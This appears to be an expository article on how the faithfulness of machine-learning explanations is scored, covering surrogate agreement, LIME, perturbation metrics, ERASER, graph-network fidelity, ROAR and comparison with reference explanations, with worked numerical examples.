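# Explanation fidelity: how it is scored, and why reference explanations score highest

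## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful to a model?

Explanation fidelity, or faithfulness, is the degree to which an explanation of a machine-learning model agrees with what the model does. A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the model's internal numbers by adjusting them until the outputs fit a set of examples. A modern neural network has millions of these numbers or more, and an engineer can print all of them and still not know why the network scored one loan applicant below another. Explainable AI methods produce something a person can read, such as a list of the inputs that mattered most. Different methods can return conflicting lists for the same model and applicant, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying VXAI*, a survey of 362 papers that propose ways of evaluating explanations. People therefore need a measure of fidelity to check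 the lists against the model.

### Models, scores and explanations

A model takes a set of input features, such as an applicant's income and debts or the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a class or a forecast. Tests of explanations usually track a single number, called the score. For a classifier, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, take the score to be the probability, or a similar value, that the model assigns to the class it predicted. They keep that class fixed when they change the input. If a model labels a photograph "wolf", the test still tracks the probability of "wolf" even after a change to the photograph makes the model label it "husky".

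People can read a small decision tree, a short set of rules or a linear formula directly, so these models need no separate explanation. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, list them as the recognised transparent models. For other models, people use post-hoc methods, which they apply after training. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, consider explanations fully faithful if they are part of the model's own design, but not if they are post-hoc. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, object that built-in interpretability is only a claim until someone has verified it. Their example is attention, a set of weights inside some networks that many researchers had read as a built-in explanation, though later work questioned this.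 The objection has little force against a three-line formula, which is both the model and its explanation, but it does apply to attention weights, which Yang and colleagues count as built-in explanations even though they are only one readable part of a large unreadable calculation.

A local explanation covers one output, such as why an applicant got a particular score, while a global explanation covers the whole model. Two common forms of explanation are feature attributions and surrogate models. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its influence on one output. A surrogate model is a simpler model, often a small tree or a linear formula, that imitates the original model's outputs. The method LIME combines the two by fitting a simple model to the original's outputs near one input and taking attributions from that simple model.

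*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that the two forms differ in how their fidelity can be measured. A surrogate makes predictions, so anyone can compare them with the model's and count the differences. A list of attributions makes no predictions by itself, so somebody first has to decide what the numbers are supposed to mean.

### Fidelity as imitation

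Jacovi and Goldberg trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 paper. By the 1990s, researchers working on rule extraction, who tried to turn trained neural networks into readable rules, were already reporting fidelity as a percentage in their results tables. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) defined the task as producing a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictive behaviour. He treated fidelity and comprehensibility as separate requirements, and predictive accuracy as a further criterion.

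The method behind that thesis was TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik had described shortly before in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN queries the network with the original training examples and new ones that it generates, records the class the network returns for each, and grows a decision tree to predict those classes. At each step, it expands the node where doing so could most improve the tree's agreement with the network.

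Craven and Shavlik then reported two percentages for each tree. Accuracy was the share of test examples that the tree classified correctly, and fidelity was the share on which the tree and the network gave the same answer. On a heart-disease data set, the tree was 81.8% accurate and agreed with its network 94.1% of the time. On a set of DNA sequences, where the task was to recognise promoters (stretches at which the reading of a gene begins), the tree's accuracy was higher than its fidelity, at 87.6% against 85.7%. The network itself was right 90.6% of the time. Because there were only two classes, one of the two had to be right whenever they disagreed, so the tree must have been right and the network wrong on nearly 6% of the test examples. Each of those examples raised the tree's accuracy and lowered its fidelity. Conversely, a surrogate that copies every answer of a bad model, including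 its mistakes, has perfect fidelity but is no more accurate than the model.

A model's success at its task also does not determine what a faithful explanation of it should contain. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. The network fit the test data almost perfectly (an R² of 0.9999, where 1 is the maximum). Because they had the equations, they could also calculate how strongly the real system responds to a small change in each variable. The network's responses could differ most from the real ones where its forecasts were best. A faithful explanation of the network has to report its responses even when they are physically wrong.

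Fidelity is also different from ease of understanding. A tree of ten thousand nodes that reproduced every output of a network would have perfect fidelity, but nobody could understand it. The the statement "The bank's model refuses everyone with a low income" is easy to understand but may be false. TREPAN has a setting that caps the size of its trees, because in some domains a close match to the network may require a very large tree. Craven and Shavlik set the cap at 15 internal nodes.

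### Fidelity and plausibility

The confusion that worries researchers most is between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was correct. Guidotti and colleagues describe a classifier that identified wolves solely by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow is faithful to that model even though it looks absurd, while a sensible-looking one that highlights the animal's snout is not.

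Some methods are designed to produce plausible explanations. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote learns to write similar ones, but nothing in that training ties them to the calculation that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst outcome is a convincing but false explanation. Their example is a judge who mistakes such an explanation for the actual reasoning of a model that predicts reoffending. The same problem arises wherever the law requires accurate reasons, as it does when American lenders refuse credit.

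An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model, so testing whether explanations help people won't reliably catch unfaithful ones. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that marks random content words as important whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking explanations, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

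They conclude that a test of fidelity should not use human judgement, or labels in which people mark what the model ought to have relied on. Someone who could already tell what the model relied on would not need the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues add the practical difficulty that a person faced with a strange explanation cannot tell whether the explanation method failed or the model really does work that way, as it did in the wolf case. Human judgement is still useful for testing whether people can understand an explanation or act on it, which is separate from testing fidelity.

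### A model with two inputs

Even with people's preferences out of the way, more than one explanation can be right. A very small model is enough to show it:

score = 2a + b

For the input a = 1, b = 4, the model's score is 6. The model is transparent, so we can see everything it does to compute that score. Which of the two features matters more?

One answer uses the slopes. Raising a by one unit raises the score by 2, and raising b by one unit raises it by 1, so the attribution is (2, 1) and a ranks first. Another answer uses contributions measured from zero. Setting a to zero lowers the score by 2, and setting b to zero lowers it by 4, so the attribution is (2, 4) and b ranks first.

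| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Value at this input | 1 | 4 |
| Slope | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution, measured from zero | 2 | 4 |

Both rows describe the model correctly. The slopes show what a small change would do, while the contributions add up to the score of 6 and show how it came about. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with two investments, which produce a future capital of 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The second is far better by slope, but if someone invests 100 in the first and 1 in the second, the first produces 105 of the final 115.

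*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) holds that the distinction disappears for a linear model, since a contribution is the slope times the feature's value. Anyone who has the slopes and the input can indeed calculate the contributions. But the two lists are not interchangeable for a reader who sees only one of them, and here they rank the features in opposite orders.

Contributions also depend on the baseline from which they are measured. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) gives the general rule for a linear model, which is that a feature's contribution is its difference from the baseline times the slope. Zero is a common baseline, but others can be used. With a baseline of a = 0, b = 3, the contributions in the small model are (2, 1). These are the same numbers as the slopes, but as contributions they add up to the difference between the model's score of 6 and its baseline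 score of 3.

Confusing an input's contribution with its slope can lead to wrong conclusions. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) uses a linear model in which each of two inputs contributes exactly +1 to the prediction, the first because a positive value meets a positive weight, the second because a negative value meets a negative weight. Someone who took the contributions (1, 1) as advice to raise both inputs together would see no change in the prediction, because the effects cancel. The slopes, one positive and one negative, correctly show that the prediction rises when the first input is raised and the second is lowered. Slopes can also be mistaken for contributions. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) warns that slopes show how far a change in an input would move the output, not which input produced it. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for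 Explanations* (2019) accordingly recommends comparing attributions only with others of the same type.

"Slope" and "contribution" are safer terms for this distinction than "local" and "global", which the literature uses inconsistently. Ancona and colleagues call slopes local and contributions global. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) does the reverse, calling the weights of a linear model the global attribution and the weights times the input the local one. Most authors use "local" for explanations of one output and "global" for explanations of the whole model.

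### Several definitions at once

Definitions of fidelity still vary. Some keep the meaning the word had in rule extraction. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), for example, defines fidelity as how well an explanation approximates the model's predictions. Dembinsky and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the explanation to reflect the model's true reasoning. The explanation must be correct and leave out nothing important, two requirements that other surveys score separately. In the small model, reporting only that b contributes 4 is correct but incomplete. Subhash and colleagues even found "fidelity" used to mean robustness, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

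An explanation can match a model's predictions without matching its reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that researchers have linked the two standards by assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption is weak, because different processes can produce the same output. A program that adds a to itself and then adds b returns the same scores as one that doubles a and then adds b, and Dembinsky and colleagues cite work on models with matching outputs and radically different inner workings. Reasoning is also harder to check than predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. Agreement with the model's behaviour is the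 more modest standard and the one that researchers can test.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that fidelity should be a matter of degree, whichever standard is used. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so any method will eventually fail a strict yes-or-no test on some input.

Shanklin and colleagues offer the most convincing account of why the definitions have not converged. In their view, researchers agree that an explanation must represent the model's behaviour accurately, but this requirement is incomplete. Only a definite statement can be accurate or inaccurate, and a list of numbers is not a statement until a reader interprets it. A reader can take (2, 4) as a forecast of how the score changes with each feature, as a ranking, or as a way of picking out the single most important feature. The numbers are exactly right as contributions from zero, but as slopes they are wrong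 about b by a factor of four. Studying the model further would not settle which reading to use, because that depends on what the explanation is for. Researchers have meanwhile built tests for many of these readings. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the measures in their 362 papers into 41 groups, of which 18 measure fidelity directly and 3 more do so in part, and found no universally accepted way to quantify fidelity.

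## How can fidelity be scored by testing the model?

Surrogate models are the easiest explanations to score, because an evaluator can compare their predictions directly with those of the original model. To score an attribution, the evaluator has to change the input, record how the model's output changes, and decide what output change the attribution implied.

### Agreement between surrogate and model

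For a model that predicts classes, the simplest measure is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the model predict the same class, which Craven and Shavlik reported for TREPAN. This measure is misleading when one class is rare. Suppose a bank's model approves 95 of every 100 applicants. A surrogate that approves everybody agrees with the model 95% of the time, yet it gets every refusal wrong, and refusals are what applicants want explained. Calculating agreement separately for each class reveals the problem, because the surrogate scores 100% on approvals and 0% on refusals. This per-class version is listed in the online catalogue that DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, publishes alongside the survey by Dembinsky and colleagues. It can use either the true labels or the model's predictions as its reference. The model's predictions suit fidelity better, since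 a true label records the correct answer, which may differ from the model's.

Agreement on classes also throws away information when the model returns a probability. A surrogate that puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 51% and a model that puts it at 99% may both approve. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, compare the probabilities themselves, using R²:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f̄)²

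Here f(x) is the model's output, g(x) is the surrogate's, and f̄ is the average of the model's outputs over the test inputs. R² is 1 when the surrogate matches the model exactly on those inputs, 0 when it does only as well as a constant guess of f̄, and negative when it does worse.

The denominator measures how much the model's outputs vary, so equal errors can produce very different scores. Suppose the surrogate is off by 0.01 on each of three inputs. R² is 0.999 if the model returns 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but −0.5 if it returns 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92. A low R² can mean that the surrogate is bad, or just that the model's outputs barely vary over the inputs tested.

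### The choice of neighbourhood

A surrogate for a single output only has to match the model near one input, so its score depends on what counts as near. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME on the argument that nothing short of the whole model can be completely faithful to it, but that a simple formula can still be faithful locally. To explain the classification of a text, LIME deletes random selections of its words and asks the model for a probability each time. It then fits a linear formula, limited to a few words, that predicts the probability from the words that remain. With photographs it greys out patches of similar pixels instead. The fitting procedure looks for a formula with a small weighted loss:

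loss = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered inputs z. D(x, z) is the distance from the original input x. The choice of width σ determines how quickly the weight falls off with distance, and therefore how large a neighbourhood of x the score covers. An altered input at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ gets 0.02.

The kind of alteration also matters. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No formula based on which patches are present can explain that model, whatever the value of σ.

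*A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives the general form of such scores. For each input x, the squared error (f(x′) − g(x′))² is averaged over points x′ in the neighbourhood of x, where f is the model and g is the surrogate made for x. These averages are then averaged over all x. The result is usually called "neighbourhood fidelity", although it measures error, so lower values are better.

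Wide neighbourhoods are harder for a simple formula to match. When Khadka and colleagues widened the radius from 0.2 to 1.0, their average R² fell only slightly, from 0.908 to 0.890, but it fell at every sample size they tried. A neighbourhood can also be too narrow. In *s-LIME* (2022), Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues found that LIME's surrogate can degenerate as σ approaches zero. LIME deletes whole words, so even the nearest altered text lies some distance from the original, and a very small σ leaves the formula with almost nothing to fit except the original text.

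A neighbourhood can also lie entirely on one side of a decision threshold. If an applicant is far above the bank's threshold, the model approves every similar applicant too, and a surrogate can reproduce those approvals while putting the threshold in the wrong place. Khadka and colleagues designed ABLE to avoid this problem. It moves each nearby point until the model's decision changes, moves it back until the decision changes again, and fits the surrogate to the resulting pairs, which straddle the threshold. Over 18 combinations of data set and model, the best version of ABLE had an average R² of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME.

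Those two figures are not fully comparable because Khadka and colleagues tested each method on points from its own neighbourhood. They tested ABLE on points within a small radius of the input and LIME on points from its own sampling procedure, so some of the difference may come from the points rather than the surrogates. A cleaner comparison would test every surrogate on the same points.

The test needs inputs that were not used to fit the surrogate, whatever the neighbourhood. A linear formula with ten adjustable weights can usually match a model exactly at ten inputs, however the model behaves between them. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating an explanation's faithfulness on the same altered inputs that LIME used to fit it, which tends to make the estimate too high when there are few of them. LIME can generate as many new inputs as needed, but the problem is worse for methods that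 reuse one fixed data set for every explanation, since a narrow neighbourhood may contain only a few of its points.

Li and colleagues measured the effect by fitting linear explanations to neural networks on several regression data sets. They used half of the held-out data to fit the explanations and the other half to test them. As the neighbourhood widened, the error on the fitting half rose steadily, so the narrowest neighbourhood would always have scored best on that half alone. The error on the test half fell over part of the range, and on most of the data sets the gap between the two errors narrowed.

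### Scores for attributions

Perturbation scores change or remove inputs and check the attribution against the movement of the model's output. The most literal of them is infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Write φ for the attribution, with one number per feature, and I for the amounts by which a perturbation reduces the features:

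infidelity = average over I of (I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The product I·φ multiplies each feature's reduction by its attribution and adds up the results, which gives the drop in the score that the attribution predicts. The square brackets contain the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so zero is perfect.

In the small model from earlier, score = 2a + b, with a = 1 and b = 4, setting b to zero lowers both b and the score by 4. The slopes (2, 1) correctly predict a drop of 4 × 1 = 4. The contributions (2, 4) predict a drop of 4 × 4 = 16, for a squared error of 144. Infidelity in this form therefore suits slopes. To score contributions, the evaluator has to replace I·φ with the plain sum of the contributions of the features that were set to zero.

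The evaluator must also choose the perturbations. Yeh and colleagues list several options, including replacing the whole input with a baseline, replacing only some features, and adding noise to the baseline. For photographs, they remove square patches because the neighbours of a single missing pixel still carry most of its information. The choice of perturbations determines which attribution gets the lowest infidelity.

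Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation instead of a squared error:

faithfulness = correlation over subsets S of (Σ φᵢ for i in S, f(x) − f(x with S at baseline))

All the subsets S have the same size. For each one, the evaluator adds up the attributions of its features, sets those features to a baseline value, and records the drop in the score. A correlation of 1 means that the drop increases linearly with the sum. In the small model, with a baseline of zero and one feature at a time, the drops are 2 for a and 4 for b. The contributions (2, 4) therefore get a correlation of 1, and the slopes (2, 1) get −1. Infidelity as first defined gave a perfect score only to the slopes. Both descriptions of this transparent model are correct, but their ranking reverses because the two formulas treat the numbers differently.

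A correlation also ignores scale. The attributions (20, 40), which overstates both contributions tenfold, and (102, 104) also score 1. Infidelity would penalise both. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge a practical difficulty too. A model with 30 features has about 30 million subsets of size ten, so the evaluator tests a random sample and gets an estimate that may be inaccurate. The evaluator must also choose a baseline. Researchers have used the average of the training data, an input for which the model's output is close to zero, and values from a model that generates realistic replacements.

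Many explanations of text classifiers only name the words that mattered, without giving them numbers. For these, *ERASER* (2019), a collection of seven text data sets that DeYoung and colleagues assembled for testing explanations, defines two scores:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the named words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the named words alone)

Here f is the probability of the class that the model originally chose. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the named words lowered the model's confidence. Confusingly, low sufficiency scores are the good ones, and a score near zero means that the named words were sufficient.

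*ERASER* applies these scores to an attribution's highest-ranked words, taking as many as people marked on average in the same data set. Another method averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. On film reviews, the words that LIME ranked highest scored 0.187 on comprehensiveness and 0.093 on sufficiency, while a random ranking scored 0.058 and 0.330. The random ranking is a useful baseline because deleting almost any words can lower the model's confidence somewhat.

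Researchers who study graph neural networks use the same two tests under other names. These networks take in a set of connected items, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and an explanation picks out a part of the graph. PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*, a function in a software library for such networks, calculates the scores as follows:

fidelity plus = share of graphs whose predicted class changes after removal of the named part

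fidelity minus = share of graphs whose predicted class changes when only the named part remains

According to *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024), an explanation with fidelity plus near 1 is necessary for the prediction, and one with fidelity minus near 0 is sufficient for it. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, also gives versions of these scores that use the predicted probability. These are more sensitive because they reflect drops in confidence too small to change the predicted class. The probability versions of fidelity plus and fidelity minus are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, respectively, averaged over graphs.

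PyTorch Geometric offers another version that counts changes in whether the prediction is correct. If the network mislabels a molecule and then gives it a different wrong label after the removal, this version counts no change. The score therefore depends partly on the network's accuracy, so comparing the predictions before and after the removal is a better measure of fidelity to the model.

An explanation can score well on all four measures simply by naming every word or the whole graph, because removing it then leaves no input and keeping it leaves the input intact. The scores are therefore meaningful only for comparing explanations of similar size, which is why *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) compares methods at matched levels of sparsity.

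### Two words that are both present

The same explanation can score well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency, or the reverse. Suppose a film review contains the words "dull" and "lifeless", and two classifiers label it negative. The first labels a review negative if it contains either word, and the second only if it contains both. For simplicity, assume each classifier gives "negative" a probability of either 1 or 0. In both cases, the explanation names only "dull".

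| | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with both words | 1 | 1 |
| Probability with "dull" alone | 1 | 0 |
| Probability with "lifeless" alone | 1 | 0 |
| Probability with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Sufficiency of naming "dull" (0 is best) | 0 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness of naming "dull" (1 is best) | 0 | 1 |

If either word is enough to produce the label, an explanation that cites only "dull" scores perfectly on sufficiency, because "dull" alone produces the label. It gets the worst possible score on comprehensiveness, because "lifeless" still produces the label when "dull" is deleted. If both words are required, the scores reverse, because "dull" alone doesn't produce the label and deleting it changes the label.

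The measurements are correct. "Dull" is sufficient for one classifier and necessary for the other, so the explanation's faithfulness depends on whether a reader takes it to mean that the word is sufficient or that it is necessary.

Naming both words gets a perfect result on both scores for both classifiers, so a reader can't tell from the scores which classifier is at work. No attribution can reach zero infidelity for either classifier if the test includes all three deletions. If either word is enough, deleting one word changes nothing and deleting both lowers the probability by 1, so the two numbers would each have to be 0 and add up to 1. If both words are needed, every deletion lowers the probability by 1, so each number would have to be 1 and so would their sum. The faithfulness correlation over single words is undefined, because both deletions produce the same drop and there is no variation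 to correlate.

### Why the scores disagree

Shanklin and colleagues tried to explain such conflicts by breaking each score into three parts. The first is a set of comparisons, which are the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model. The second is an assessment rule for which results count in the explanation's favour. The third is a way of combining the assessments into one number, usually the mean. They rewrote eight published scores in this form and checked that each rewritten score ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

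| Score | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Chosen perturbations of the input | Predicted change close to the actual change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Subsets of one size, set to a baseline | Larger attributions going with larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named features deleted | A large drop | Single comparison |
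| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked features replaced, from few to many | A large drop | Mean |
| Prediction gap on important features | Noise added to the top-ranked features | A large change in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the named features kept | A small drop | Single comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred copy | A high score | Mean |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise added to all other features | A small change in either direction | Mean |

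Comprehensiveness and the prediction gap on important features both test whether the model depends on the features an explanation picked out. But if deleting a word makes the model more confident, comprehensiveness is negative, whereas the prediction gap is high for any large change in the prediction, whether up or down.

Shanklin and colleagues call two scores rank-non-equivalent if there is at least one case in which they strictly rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. The definition requires only one such case, so two scores can meet it and still agree most of the time. To show that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all conflict with one another, they constructed a model with four features that are either on or off. Its score is 20 with all four on, and switching off one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They then compared three attributions,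 taking the top two features of each as the named features:

| Attribution | Infidelity (low is best) | Sufficiency (low is best) | Comprehensiveness (high is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution comes first on one fidelity score. The attribution that reports exactly how much the model's score drops when each feature is switched off alone comes last on the other two, because features combine. The first feature matters most when the other three are on, but the first two features alone give a model score of only 1 out of 20. Switching a feature on never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't strange.

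Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible causes of such conflicts. Researchers might hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is. They might share one idea but measure it with different amounts of error. Or the shared idea might be incomplete, so that researchers fill the gaps differently in each score. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the third. They think measurement error can't be the cause because the scores define different quantities, so a perfect calculation of each would still produce the conflict in the table. They also see no rival ideas among the eight scores, since all of them check a claim about the model against the model's outputs.

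The case against measurement error is convincing, and the two-word example supports it because every number there is exact. The case against rival ideas is weaker. Shanklin and colleagues admit a score to their framework only if it judges explanations by the model's outputs at the original and altered inputs, so the scores they include must share that standard. The framework excludes tests based on a rival idea, that a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal calculation. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and lists of named features, scored by a model's responses. They also concede that some choices, such as what to put in place of a removed feature, may be matters of measurement in one setting and of meaning in another.

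Their practical advice still holds despite this objection. An evaluator should state what the explanation claims, choose the comparisons, assessment and aggregation that test that claim, and justify each choice by the explanation's purpose. Without that information, a high score on a "faithfulness metric" is hard to interpret. They try to follow this advice for the notices that American lenders send with credit refusals.

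### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Every perturbation score relies on the model's response to altered inputs, and many of these inputs are unlike anything in the training data. A review with its adjectives deleted may be ungrammatical, and a photograph partly covered by grey squares is unlike most photographs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the output may change because of this unfamiliarity. The evaluator would then credit the explanation for a drop caused by the damage to the picture.

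Some of the results in *ERASER* are hard to interpret for this reason. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's top words had a sufficiency of −0.154, so the model was more confident given only those words than given the full passage. The missing text may have contained evidence for the other answer, or the model may behave erratically on fragments. The score alone isn't enough to tell which.

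Removing part of a graph also shifts it away from normal data. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) shows that this shift often makes fidelity plus and fidelity minus disagree with a formal definition of a good explanation, which is based on how much information the part named by the explanation carries about the label.

Surrogates partly avoid this problem, because an evaluator can test them on real inputs. Li and colleagues propose taking the explanations made for points near a real input and testing them on that input, whereas the usual procedure tests a real input's own explanation on noisy copies of it. This doesn't help with comprehensiveness or sufficiency, which by definition require removing part of the input.

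*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Hooker and colleagues, proposes an improved removal test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The evaluator uses an explanation method to rank the pixels of every image in a data set, removes the top-ranked share from each image, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on images with missing pixels, such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. If its accuracy falls, the removed pixels must have carried information that the rest did not, and the method that causes the largest fall scores highest. Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data whose informative features were known. In one test, accuracy held steady until 75% of the inputs had been removed, when the removal reached those features.

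Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each method at each level of removal to average out random variation between runs, so comparing eight methods at five levels would take 200 training runs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* restricted its ROAR experiment to CIFAR-10, a set of small images, because of the computation required. For three well-known methods in that experiment, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Two other methods did slightly better than the paper's own, apparently because their maps were smoother. Their advantage disappeared when the researchers smoothed the maps from the paper's method.

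That result is worrying because smoothing a map adds no information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) generalised this concern in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They processed attribution maps without using the model or the data. Such processing cannot add information about how the model decides, by a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They traced the effect to a bias in favour of blurry maps, which they found on three image data sets and in a later variant of the test called ROAD. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are redundant, which is why Yeh and colleagues removed whole squares. The new model can use neighbouring pixels to fill in much of what is missing when a sharp map removes scattered pixels, but less when a blurry map removes whole regions.

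*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new model can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If an explanation method traces the outline of a bird exactly, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a model can learn to recognise birds from the hole's shape.

ROAR's most serious weakness as a test of fidelity is that it measures the accuracy of a different model from the one the explanation describes. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework because it changes the model as well as the input. Hooker and colleagues themselves note that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Suppose "dull" and "lifeless" always occur together in the training reviews, and the original classifier relies on "dull" alone. An explanation that names "dull" is correct.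 But when ROAR deletes the word and trains a new model, that model learns from "lifeless" instead, so accuracy doesn't fall and the explanation gets no credit.

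## How is an explanation scored against a reference explanation?

An evaluator can also score an explanation by comparing it with an explanation of the same output from a method the evaluator trusts. The evaluator then doesn't have to decide which features to delete or what an attribution implies about the output, because those choices are already built into the trusted method and become the standard.

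### Two models and two explanations

Schneider, Handali and colleagues (2020) developed a score of this kind in *Deceptive AI Explanations* to study deliberately falsified explanations. An employer might falsify explanations to hide that its hiring model uses gender, or a company might do so to keep competitors from reconstructing its model.

A later version of the paper, by Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, defines two models and two explanations. The reference model, M*, is a benign model whose decisions count as the true ones. The deployed model, M′, is one that a deceiver may have altered. The reference method, H*, is an established explanation method, and its unaltered output for a given input, decision and model is the reference explanation. H is the explanation that people see.

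The experiments used Grad-CAM as the reference method. It works backwards through a neural network from the score for one class and gives each part of the input a number for how much it supported that class. People mostly use it on photographs, but Schneider and colleagues applied it to networks that classify film reviews and scientific abstracts.

The decision and the explanation can each be true or false, which makes four combinations. Suppose the reference model classifies a film review as positive. An honest operator reports "positive" and highlights the words that Grad-CAM found, so both are true. A dishonest operator may report "positive" but alter the highlights, which makes only the explanation false. Or the operator may report "negative" and highlight the words that Grad-CAM finds in favour of "negative". The decision is then false, but the explanation is true in the sense that it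 gives the reasons that would have led to that decision. Grad-CAM can produce this explanation because it can start from the score for any class. The operator may also report "negative" with altered highlights, which makes both false. The paper gives these combinations two-letter codes, but its diagram and text use them inconsistently.

### The two formulas

The framework has two measures of fidelity, and they compare the explanation with different things.

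decision fidelity = −L(g(x, H), M*(x))

Here g is a classifier that predicts the decision from the input x and the explanation H. L is 0 if g predicts the reference model's decision and 1 if it doesn't. The best possible score is therefore 0, and the average score over many inputs is minus g's error rate.

explanation fidelity score = 1 − ‖R − H‖ / ‖R‖, where R = H*(x, y, M′)

R is the reference explanation of the deployed model for the reported decision y. The double bars mean the length of a vector, so the fraction is the distance between the two explanations divided by the length of the reference explanation.

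An explanation can score high on one measure and low on the other. If the operator reports "negative" for the positive review and shows Grad-CAM's highlights for "negative", H equals R and the explanation fidelity score is 1. Decision fidelity is likely to be poor, because the highlights lead g towards "negative" while the reference model's decision was "positive". The opposite happens if the operator multiplies each feature's relevance by a positive constant specific to that feature. Schneider and colleagues point out that g could learn these constants from examples and still recover every decision, even though the relevance values are far from the reference.

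An explanation can also have decision fidelity when it omits a factor that influences the model. In the paper's example, gender influences a hiring model, but one candidate's qualifications and social skills are enough to decide the case. Even if the explanation leaves out gender, g can still recover the decision.

A more serious weakness is that g receives the input as well as the explanation. A capable g could classify the review from its words without using the highlights, and then every explanation would get the same decision fidelity. Reporting how much the explanation improves on what g can do with the input alone would be more informative.

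### Scores for a reference of (3, 4, 0)

Suppose the reference explanation gives three features the values 3, 4 and 0. Its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared values, is 5.

| Change to the reference | Explanation | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| First two values swapped | (4, 3, 0) | 1.41 | 0.72 |
| First feature omitted | (0, 4, 0) | 3 | 0.4 |
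| Second feature omitted | (3, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.2 |
| Everything omitted | (0, 0, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| Everything doubled | (6, 8, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| All signs reversed | (−3, −4, 0) | 10 | −1 |
| Everything tripled | (9, 12, 0) | 10 | −1 |

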